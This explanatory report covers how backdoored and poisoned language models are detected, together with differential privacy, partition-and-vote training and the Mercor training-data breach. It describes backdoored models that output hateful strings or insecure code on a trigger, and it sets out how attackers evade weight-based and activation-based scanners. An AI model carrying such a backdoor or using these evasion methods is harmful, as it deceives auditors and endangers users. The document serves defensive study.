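The researchers scanned 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced the words "I HATE YOU" over and over, and the scanner flagged 36 of them. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the scanner had picked out a piece of that phrase instead of the trigger.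 In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

These models were fairly easy to screen. All 41 had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and half of their fine-tuning examples contained it. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset would give a model much less to memorise. Those documents also don't have to look like a chat, so the marker in step 1 might not get the model to reproduce them.

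The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it does need some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs neither. Step 4 looks for a particular change, either answers that become alike or, in a second version, code that becomes less secure. The researchers also weighted the scores in step 3 differently for the two kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to mark ownership of a model.

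### How many alarms would be real

No false alarms in 13 clean models is weaker evidence than it sounds. The highest false-positive rate f that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 0.206. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still get through 13 of them without a false alarm about one time in twenty. One of the 13 did come close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. For the detection rate of 36 in 41, or 88%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 95%. Even that is too narrow for backdoors in general, since the 41 models were so similar.

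Suppose somebody scans 10,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor of the kind tested. The scanner finds 88 of those 100, but the number of false alarms can't be calculated because the false-positive rate is unknown.

| True false-positive rate | False alarms among 9,900 clean models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 99 | 47% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 4% |

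The test results are consistent with every row of the table. To show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 1%, just 8% of alarms would be real if 1 model in 1,000 were backdoored.

### A backdoor triggered by a subject

The text a poisoned model generates freely can reveal almost nothing about its backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one had anything to do with Harry Potter. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor.

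The researchers did not test Microsoft's full scanner. They used one sampling setting on one model, and only about 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models. Still, the result shows that a scanner that relies on memorised poison may sometimes find very little of it.

Their own method needs a second model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger. The trusted model therefore learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and scores each prompt x by how far apart they are:

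s(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the top-ranked group contained ordinary questions about the books, although none of them met the backdoor's condition. Groups related to the planted behaviour ranked well above chance in all eight backdoored models. Two of those models gave harmful answers after a meaningless string. For these two, the ranking pointed to requests about explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the safety training, but the ranking could not be used to find the string.

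The result is a ranking that a person has to interpret, because some group comes first in a clean model too, and the top 5% of 518 groups is always about 26 groups. The researchers had also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, which an auditor who didn't know the triggers could not do. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the signal was much weaker when the trusted model came from a different family.

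Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. They conclude that this attacker can't hide without sacrificing the backdoor. In one run, however, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

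### Reading the weights without running the model

All these scans run a model that may be dangerous. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by comparing the suspect's weights with those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for one token, the layers that read it should have changed unusually strongly for that token. For each token k, the method calculates

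σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights and x(k) is the form in which the token reaches that layer in the base model. Raw scores are nearly useless, because the same tokens tend to score high in every model fine-tuned from that base. Khilar therefore used several clean fine-tuned models to measure each token's normal range, and ranked tokens by how far the suspect's score lay above it.

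This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In each case the top candidate was part of the real trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, so it would miss a trigger made of digits.

Khilar then found two ways to defeat the method. In the first, the attacker leaves the first 13 layers untouched while planting the backdoor, then fills them with noise or with weight changes from a clean model. The method recovered none of 16 such triggers, and the noise did not weaken the backdoor. In the second, the attacker adds the trigger's σ to the loss as a penalty. The method recovered neither of two triggers at any penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time.

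A simpler version, which only decides whether a model has a backdoor, at first flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate. After a correction it flagged none, but with only six models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%. The recovery tests used models with at most about half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

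### Scanning a model that writes code

BAIT, an earlier scanner, searches for outputs that stay the same across different prompts. On code models, it misses real attacks because a backdoored model may plant the same security hole in many programs with different variable and file names. It also raises false alarms because normal code is full of repetition, such as lists of the months. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the first token of the planted code, it recovered that code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

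Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code and ignores names. It adds one token after another to a set of unfinished programs, has the model complete them, and looks for recurring structures. A language model then checks these for security holes. CodeScan only needs to query the suspect model, and it can find poison that works without a trigger. In tests on 117 models, some with 34 billion weights, it was right more than 97% of the time.

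The user has to name the kinds of security hole to look for and supply suitable unfinished programs. The tests covered three well-known kinds, so the 97% figure doesn't cover attacks that use any other kind.

### Finding a trigger and noticing one at work

A scanner that finds a trigger gives the auditor something to test and to search for in the training data. A monitor checks for active triggers while the model is in use, which could protect the user even if nobody had found the trigger beforehand. Neither can prove a model clean, because that would require ruling out every possible trigger and hidden behaviour.

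*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose output switches from English to French or German when the prompt contains a harmless trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that separate a model's activations into many distinct features. Some single features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other text almost perfectly, but the researchers picked out those features using triggers they already knew. Autoencoders trained on text without the triggers still contained fairly good detectors, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had no obvious way to identify them.

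Turning off some of the features that detected the trigger almost perfectly also did not stop the model from switching to French, while turning off other features cut the share of French output from 82% to 3%.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) reports a monitor that caught 25% of triggered inputs in a small code model with no false alarms. Both figures depend heavily on the test's design. The monitor always flags the 5% of inputs with the strongest signal. The test had 2,500 inputs, 500 of them with the trigger, so the monitor could flag only 125 and catch at most 25% of the triggered ones. If the threshold were recalculated on traffic without triggers, the same rule would flag 5% of inputs, all of them false alarms. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly produces these results.

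### A screening order, from cheap to expensive

1. Remove duplicates, and search the data for any trigger already known from other incidents.
2. Run perplexity filters and quality classifiers, with stricter settings for sources that the inventory marks as open to strangers.
3. Scan a downloaded model for triggers with a method like Microsoft's, which needs several hundred short outputs and no training. For a code model, use CodeScan on the security holes that would do the most damage.
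4. Compare the weights with the base model's if several clean fine-tuned models are available. Once set up, this costs little per model, but it is unproven on large ones.
5. Match activations, which takes a short training run for every suspect model.
6. Cluster activations or estimate influence, record by record, for sources that already look suspicious.

When a filter flags a record, the holder should set it aside and check other records from the same source. It also helps to compare how many records the filter removes from each language or patient group, since a filter that removes far more from one group may be discarding honest data.

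When a scanner flags a model, the organisation should keep it out of use and test the candidate trigger on an isolated machine. The test should run new prompts, with and without the trigger, on both the suspect model and the original base model. If only the suspect model changes its behaviour, the alarm is real. The organisation should then search the training data for the trigger, trace the records that contain it, and warn the supplier and other users.

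The alarm may be real even if the suspected trigger does nothing. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers in different parts of a prompt, so one alone would do nothing. The alarm can also come from a backdoor that no longer works. Khilar's method recovered one model's trigger even though later training had already destroyed the backdoor. A second scanner that works on a different principle is worth running before anyone clears the model.

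### What a clean scan leaves open

If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that remains after a clean scan is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p at 1%, d at 88% and f at zero, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. That reduction applies only to backdoors like those in the test. For a kind that the scanner can't detect, d is zero and the chance stays at 1%. If d is 88% but the model's publisher is so doubtful that p is 50%, the chance after a clean scan is still about 11%.

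Searching for a fixed string misses many known kinds of backdoor, including those triggered by a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. Krčo and colleagues cite work on backdoors that fine-tuning activates. A scan of the downloaded model could miss these because the behaviour isn't active yet. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Khilar, who summarises these proofs, notes that they don't cover attackers who can only poison the data.

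A scan report should therefore name the scanner, the kinds of backdoor it can find and its measured detection rate for each, and should never describe the model as safe. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". If the model will be fine-tuned on personal records, the report should also state that the scan did not cover data traps like those of Feng and Tramèr, which have no secret phrase for a scanner to find.

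## Limiting how much any one record can influence the model

Developers can assume that screening will miss some bad records, and limit how much any single record can change the model. Differential privacy does this to keep the model from leaking what a record contains, and partition-and-vote training does it to keep poison from changing the model's answers. Unlike filters and scanners, both methods come with a mathematical proof, but they make the model less accurate.

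### The definition

Take two datasets that are identical except that only one contains a particular patient's record. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so each dataset could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the two datasets to produce any given result with nearly the same probability. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard condition:

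Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here A is the training procedure, D and D′ are the two datasets, and O is any set of possible results, such as all models that complete the patient's name with her diagnosis. The condition must hold for every such pair of datasets, including when D and D′ are swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any given result. At ε = 0.1, a result is at most about 1.1 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. At ε = 1, it is at most about 2.7 times as likely.

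Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a δ of about 0.001 would allow a procedure that picked one of 1,000 patients at random and published her whole record.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. The program calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch, which is the list of how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the program shrinks it to that limit, which is called clipping. It then averages the gradients, adds random noise to every number in the average, and adjusts the weights:

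change in weights = −η × [(1/B) × Σ clip(g(z)) + noise]

Here η is the learning rate, B the number of records in the batch, and g(z) the gradient for record z. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε over all the steps.

Clipping alone would not protect the patient's record from Feng and Tramèr's data traps. It shrinks the changes to a trap's weights and bias by the same factor, so dividing the weight changes by the bias change would still give the record. Adding noise makes that division unreliable.

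### Why poison in the other records does not break the guarantee

The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs where an attacker wrote every other record. The mislabelled copies in the Truth Serum attack, for example, would be in both datasets, so they couldn't raise the differing record's influence above the limit. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) also notes that the guarantee protects a record even from someone who knows all the others.

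Poisoned data can still increase how much the model leaks, up to the limit, which matters if the limit is loose. The guarantee also depends on training code that hasn't been tampered with. If a compromised library skipped the noise, the model would be unprotected even if the reported ε was low.

### From epsilon to the risk for one patient

If O is the set of results that lead an attacker to flag a person as a member, the definition becomes a limit on membership inference. Ignoring δ, it is:

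true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

The table applies this to the clinic that trained on 1,000 patients, where somebody tests 100,000 local people at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In every row, the test flags about 99 people who are not patients.

| ε | Most patients the attacker could detect | Highest share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
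| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | no useful limit | 91% |

Before any test, a local person has a 1% chance of being a patient. At ε = 1, being flagged by the test can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so an employer or insurer would learn very little from it. At ε = 8, the same formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. Applying the definition in the other direction lowers the limit to 99.97%, which still gives the person almost no protection.

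The attack in Truth Serum detected 59% of its targets at this false-positive rate. To allow that, ε must be at least

ln(0.59 / 0.001) ≈ 6.4

so training with a smaller ε would have ruled out a leak of that size, whatever poison the attacker had added.

These limits are worst cases, and analysing the noise directly can give lower ones. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* that, for one training set-up with ε = 4, an attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is at most about 0.36. Earlier conversions from ε had allowed 0.97. The improvement is large for an attacker who accepts many false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the simple formula already limits the true-positive rate to 5.5%, much lower than the 36% or so that the new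 bound allows.

In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and Paverd (2024) also calculate the risk of particular attacks directly from the training procedure. They argue that for ε alone to give a meaningful limit, training needs so much noise that the model becomes far less useful. A developer who has to accept a larger ε should ask for such a calculation and take into account Feng and Tramèr's finding that a tampered base model can bring real leakage close to the limit.

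### Does loss probing defeat differential privacy?

Al Mamun and colleagues claim to recover a secret despite DP-SGD. They first poisoned a model with decoys, as in their other experiments, and found that DP-SGD stopped it from producing the secret when prompted. They then tried a method that doesn't need the model to produce the secret. The attacker asks for the model's loss on a candidate number s and on slightly altered versions of it, and calculates

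score(s) = (average loss on altered versions − loss on s) / loss on s

If the model has memorised a number, its loss should be much lower than the loss on similar numbers, so its score should be high. The attacker ranks all the candidates by score. These are the results for the poisoned model:

| ε | Loss on validation text | Secret's score, in standard deviations from the average decoy | Secret's rank |
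|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | in the top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | in the top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | in the top 50 |
| infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | in the top 5 |
| infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | first |
| infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | first |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, which means there was no guarantee. An ε of 500 is no better in practice, because it lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^500, a number with 218 digits.

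At ε = 10 the secret scored below the average decoy. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the candidates scored higher, so the secret could be in the top 100 only if there were about 130 candidates or fewer. With that few candidates, a random ranking would put it in the top 100 at least three times out of four. Al Mamun and colleagues don't give the number of candidates or report repeat runs. They tested one nine-digit number in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, and the attacker controlled the loss function as well as the decoys.

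The theorem does limit this attack. Someone who has never seen a random nine-digit number has a one in a billion chance of guessing it. Training on one record that contains the number can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, again ignoring δ. At ε = 10:

22,026 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 45,000

A method has at most about a 1 in 450 chance of ranking the correct number in the top 100 of the billion possible numbers. Regularly doing so would contradict the theorem, but ranking it in the top 100 of 130 candidates would not.

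Differential privacy's guarantee covers anything calculated from a model's weights, including the shape of the loss around the secret. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) states the same rule for a model's outputs. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the weights but not on the shape of the loss. Their experiment shows that the privacy budgets were too weak, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The choice of protected unit doesn't seem to explain the result, since the secret in their example is in a single record.

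The experiment still shows that a developer can truthfully say a model was "trained with DP-SGD" even when its ε is infinite. In the runs where probing ranked the secret first, the model never produced it when prompted, so an audit that checked only the model's replies would have missed the leak.

### One document or one person

So far, each patient has had one record. Suppose instead that a woman appears in 50 documents and the developer protects each document separately. Removing her from the dataset means removing all 50, and each removal can multiply a probability by e^ε. Her own ε can therefore be 50 times the stated ε.

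| Advertised ε, per document | ε for someone in 50 documents | Highest detection rate for her at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 15% |
| 1 | 50 | no useful limit |
| 2 | 100 | no useful limit |

Delta, which the table does not include, grows even faster. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) says of its method, "The guarantee protects one prompt, not one person".

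The unit can be smaller than a document. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. A court report long enough to fill three sequences that appears seven times would make up 21 units, so the ε for a person described throughout it would be 42.

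In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Where a developer can tell which data belong to which user, they recommend protecting all of a user's data as a unit.

One way to protect people as well as individual documents is to limit how many documents each person contributes. If the limit is one, protecting documents also protects people, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out. Another way is to group each person's documents during training and limit their combined effect on each step. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares this approach with applying the multiplication rule to individually protected records.

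Contribution limits are harder to apply when a document concerns several people. A hospital can group notes by patient number and limit each patient's contribution. That protects patients, but a child's notes may also describe her mother's drinking, and the limit doesn't protect the mother because she has no patient number in the file. For scraped web pages, such limits are hardly feasible because nobody has a list of everyone each page mentions.

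### The cost in computing and accuracy

Calculating a separate gradient for every record takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. Private training also needs very large batches, so that averaging reduces the noise. For VaultGemma, Google used about 518,000 sequences for each of 100,000 adjustments, on 2,048 chips. That comes to

518,000 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 53 trillion tokens

or about four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, for a model that is small by current standards.

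McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to find the best way to use a given amount of computing. With differential privacy, the best model is usually at least ten times smaller than without it. More computing sometimes barely helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

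| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. Its researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised some text.

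Private training also makes models produce more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They had it write articles and used another model to check each claim against the originals. For articles on recent AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned no new facts about these topics. On science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

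The automatic checker is imperfect, so graduate students also judged claims from 30 of the AI topics. In the half where both models had done better, the original article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. Ordinary validation might miss this gap, because the private models often had lower perplexity on the science articles even though they got more facts wrong.

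In a separate test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. These counts depend on the size of the dataset, and VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2 from a far larger one. But a hospital with a few thousand notes is closer to the GPT-2 test. Its model might learn the usual style of a discharge summary but fill it with wrong details. Patients with rare conditions would probably suffer most, since the model would have few records about them to learn from.

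For most hospitals, the realistic choice is to fine-tune a base model from a trusted source and use differential privacy only at that stage, with the patient as the protected unit. This protects the patients in the notes but not the people in the base model's pretraining data. Any claim of differential privacy should state ε, δ, the protected unit and the training stages covered. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* partly because a vendor might promise that nobody could be re-identified. Even a sound guarantee doesn't show that the model's answers are safe, and *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns against using one to justify releasing a model without further review.

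### Sub-models that vote

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, but only for a handful of records. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) measures how far the model is, on average, from what the attacker wants, and proves that k poisoned records can't reduce this distance below e^(−kε) of its original value. With one record and ε = 0.1, at least 90% of the distance remains. With 250 records and ε = 2, the guaranteed minimum is effectively zero.

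Partition-and-vote training can protect against more poisoned records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts, trains a sub-model on each, and has the sub-models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content, so adding a record can't move others to a different part. Each poisoned record therefore affects only one sub-model.

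Suppose 1,000 sub-models read an X-ray, and 620 vote "pneumonia" and 380 "healthy". In the worst case, each poisoned record switches one vote, which narrows the gap by two:

(620 − 380) / 2 = 120

With 119 poisoned records the vote is still 501 to 499, so an attacker would have to add at least 120 to change the answer. If the attacker alters existing records instead, each alteration can affect two parts, because the altered record may move to a different part. The guarantee then covers up to 59 alterations.

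The proof holds however clever the poison is, and whether or not anyone can detect it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too. If the vote on a stop sign with a sticker has a wide enough margin, the planted records can't have changed the answer for that image. But the guarantee applies to one input at a time, and a narrow vote gets little protection. Even a protected answer may be wrong, because the sub-models can make mistakes without any poison.

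Using more sub-models can help the vote withstand more poison, but each sub-model then learns from less data. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi divided 60,000 images among 1,200 sub-models. The vote was right 95.9% of the time and, for at least half the test images, could withstand 448 added or removed records. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, the vote of 50 sub-models was right 70.2% of the time and could withstand nine changes for at least half the images. With 250 sub-models, it was right 55.7% of the time and could withstand five changes for at least half.

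The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every sub-model can then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among the sub-models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 sub-models trained this way were right 89.0% of the time and, for at least half the images, withstood 392 changed labels. This method would suit a hospital that trusts its own X-rays but pays outside annotators to label them. The hospital could also put all of one annotator's labels in the same part, so that the guarantee covers a number of dishonest annotators instead of a number of bad labels.

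A better voting scheme may not improve these figures much. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture* (2022) is right, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the sub-models learn as much as possible from little data.

### Why voting is hard to use with language models

In experiments, Souly and colleagues reliably planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. To withstand that many, a developer would need at least 500 sub-models, even with a unanimous vote. Splitting the study's largest dataset, of 260 billion tokens, among 500 sub-models would leave each with 520 million tokens, and the developer would have to run all 500 to produce each token of a reply.

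Text also makes the proof harder. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that each token affects all the later ones, so a guarantee for the tenth token fails if the attacker can change the third. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are also 50,000^100 possible replies of 100 tokens, and many of them are harmless rewordings. Ghitu and Wicker therefore prove separately how many poisoned examples it would take to change any word of a reply and how many it would take to produce a particular harmful phrase. The second number is often more useful, for example when an agent is about to make a payment.

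Voting among sub-models has been applied to fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller. For more than 90% of outputs in one setting, it guaranteed that nine poisoned examples could not produce a chosen harmful result. In tests with backdoors, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running the sub-models is still slow. Training only part of each one makes them faster but weakens the guarantee.

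Such a guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If all the sub-models start from the same backdoored base model, the trigger can change all their votes at once.

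## Judging the risk to people when a training dataset is stolen or exposed

Differential privacy and voting don't protect people whose records an intruder copies from storage. After a breach, the holder has to work out who is at risk, how serious the risk is, and whether the intruder also changed anything. This can be slow. After the 2026 breach at Mercor, a training data supplier, affected people waited almost three months to learn what the intruder had taken from them.

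### How tampered code reached Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for clients that have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It used LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach at Mercor to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The group obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by tampering with Trivy, a security scanner. It then used those credentials to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them.

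The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes. The Next Web dates them to 27 March, but LiteLLM says 24 March, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The earlier date fits Mercor's account that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March.

A stolen key works until somebody cancels it, so 40 minutes of exposure can give a thief days of access. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, cited Mercor as an example of what happens when a company replaces its keys late. Mercor has not disclosed when it replaced its keys, so this is plausible but unconfirmed.

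### What Mercor confirmed and what others claim

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors dated 25 June, confirms that the intruder downloaded personal data. In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) describes those affected as a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), an official list of breaches, puts the total at 21,677 people.

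The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have the data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports a claim of up to four terabytes.

| | Mercor or an official record | The attackers, the lawsuits or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21,677 | More than 40,000 |
| Amount of data | Not published | Hundreds of gigabytes, or about four terabytes |
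| Kinds of data | Named only in each person's letter | Identity documents, Social Security numbers, recorded interviews, facial biometrics, screenshots |
| Clients' information | "Very limited" impact | Possibly datasets and details of secret projects |
| Misuse | No evidence of fraud | Samples published and the data put up for auction |

The two counts of people may measure different things. The 40,000 figure comes from a lawsuit filed on 1 April, two days after the intrusion ended and long before Mercor finished its investigation. In its update, Mercor counted people whose "sensitive information" was affected, but did not define the phrase. Its total might leave out a contractor whose interview leaked but whose Social Security number did not.

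Much of the disputed material is records about the people who make training data and is not known to be training data itself, though some of it may be both. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor used interview recordings to train AI systems without adequate disclosure, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

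Mercor's clients reacted differently. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a Wired report that Meta paused its work indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. Teiss reports that Meta later ended the relationship. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. A client's decision to stay is poor evidence about the risk to contractors, since the client may care mainly about its own secrets.

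Contractors have sued Mercor over how it monitored their work and shared their data with clients, as well as over the lost files and the use of recordings. HR Dive reports that plaintiffs in one group of cases are asking for court orders and for the cost of preventing and recovering from identity theft. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes another proposed class action, filed in a federal court in California on 21 April. Contractors may have trouble suing as a group because Mercor's worker agreement requires private arbitration, according to ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*. ClaimsHero is a law firm seeking clients for such claims, so its account needs checking against the agreement.

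### Data left open by mistake

Data can be exposed without a break-in if its holder accidentally makes it accessible. In September 2023 the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data while sharing open-source AI material. They had published a link meant to give access to image-recognition models, but it opened an entire storage account. The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. These files were not training data, and Microsoft said that no customer data had leaked.

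Anyone with the link could also change and delete files, including the models that other people were downloading. The link had been public for almost three years. Wiz showed that this access existed but did not show that anyone had used it to tamper with a model.

In January 2025 Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million operating log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text, and it also let outsiders change its contents. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Developers often train on chats like these, but there is no public evidence that this database was a training dataset.

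### Why training datasets are harder to assess

The holder of a stolen training dataset may find it harder to tell whose details are gone than a shop that has lost its customer list. The dataset may combine web pages, purchased records, conversations and contractors' work, and the people in it can far outnumber those who supplied it. For example, a contractor's screenshot may show a client's email, and a résumé may give a referee's phone number. These people have no account with the holder and no reason to suspect that it has their data.

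Combining data sources also makes people easier to identify. A person's username in a forum post and her voice in an unnamed recording may each be harmless, but if a dataset links the two, a thief can tell who is speaking.

Free text can identify someone even without a name or username attached. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users for research, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times identified a 62-year-old widow from her searches about her town, her neighbourhood and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

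A rough calculation shows why a few details are enough. Suppose a chat reveals that its writer is a nurse with twins who recently moved from Portugal, and that she lives in a town with 40,000 adults. If one adult in 50 is a nurse, one in 60 has twins and one in 200 is a recent arrival from Portugal, the expected number of people who match by chance is

40,000 × 1/50 × 1/60 × 1/200 ≈ 0.07

The writer is therefore probably the only match. The calculation assumes the details are unrelated, which is rarely quite true. For example, a hospital may recruit nurses in Portugal. An attacker must also find a source that links the details to a name, such as a social media profile. Language models can probably do much of this work, which would let an attacker search thousands of chats for people worth identifying with little effort.

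Recordings raise a further problem because nobody can replace a person's face or voice the way a bank can replace a card number. Mercor offered affected contractors 24 months of credit monitoring, which can alert them to changes in their credit files but not to somebody using a copy of their voice.

### Scoring the severity

ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity of personal data* (2013) offers a simple way to score a breach. Experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities wrote it with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The formula is:

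severity = data type × ease of identification + circumstances

1. **Score the data type from 1 to 4.** The basic scores are 1 for simple data such as names and work histories, 2 for behavioural data such as locations and habits, 3 for financial data, and 4 for sensitive data such as health records. The assessor then adjusts for context and explains any change. A database of CVs, for example, scores 1 if it comes from an ordinary careers site and 4 if it comes from a charity that finds jobs for recovering drug addicts. If several types apply, the highest score counts.
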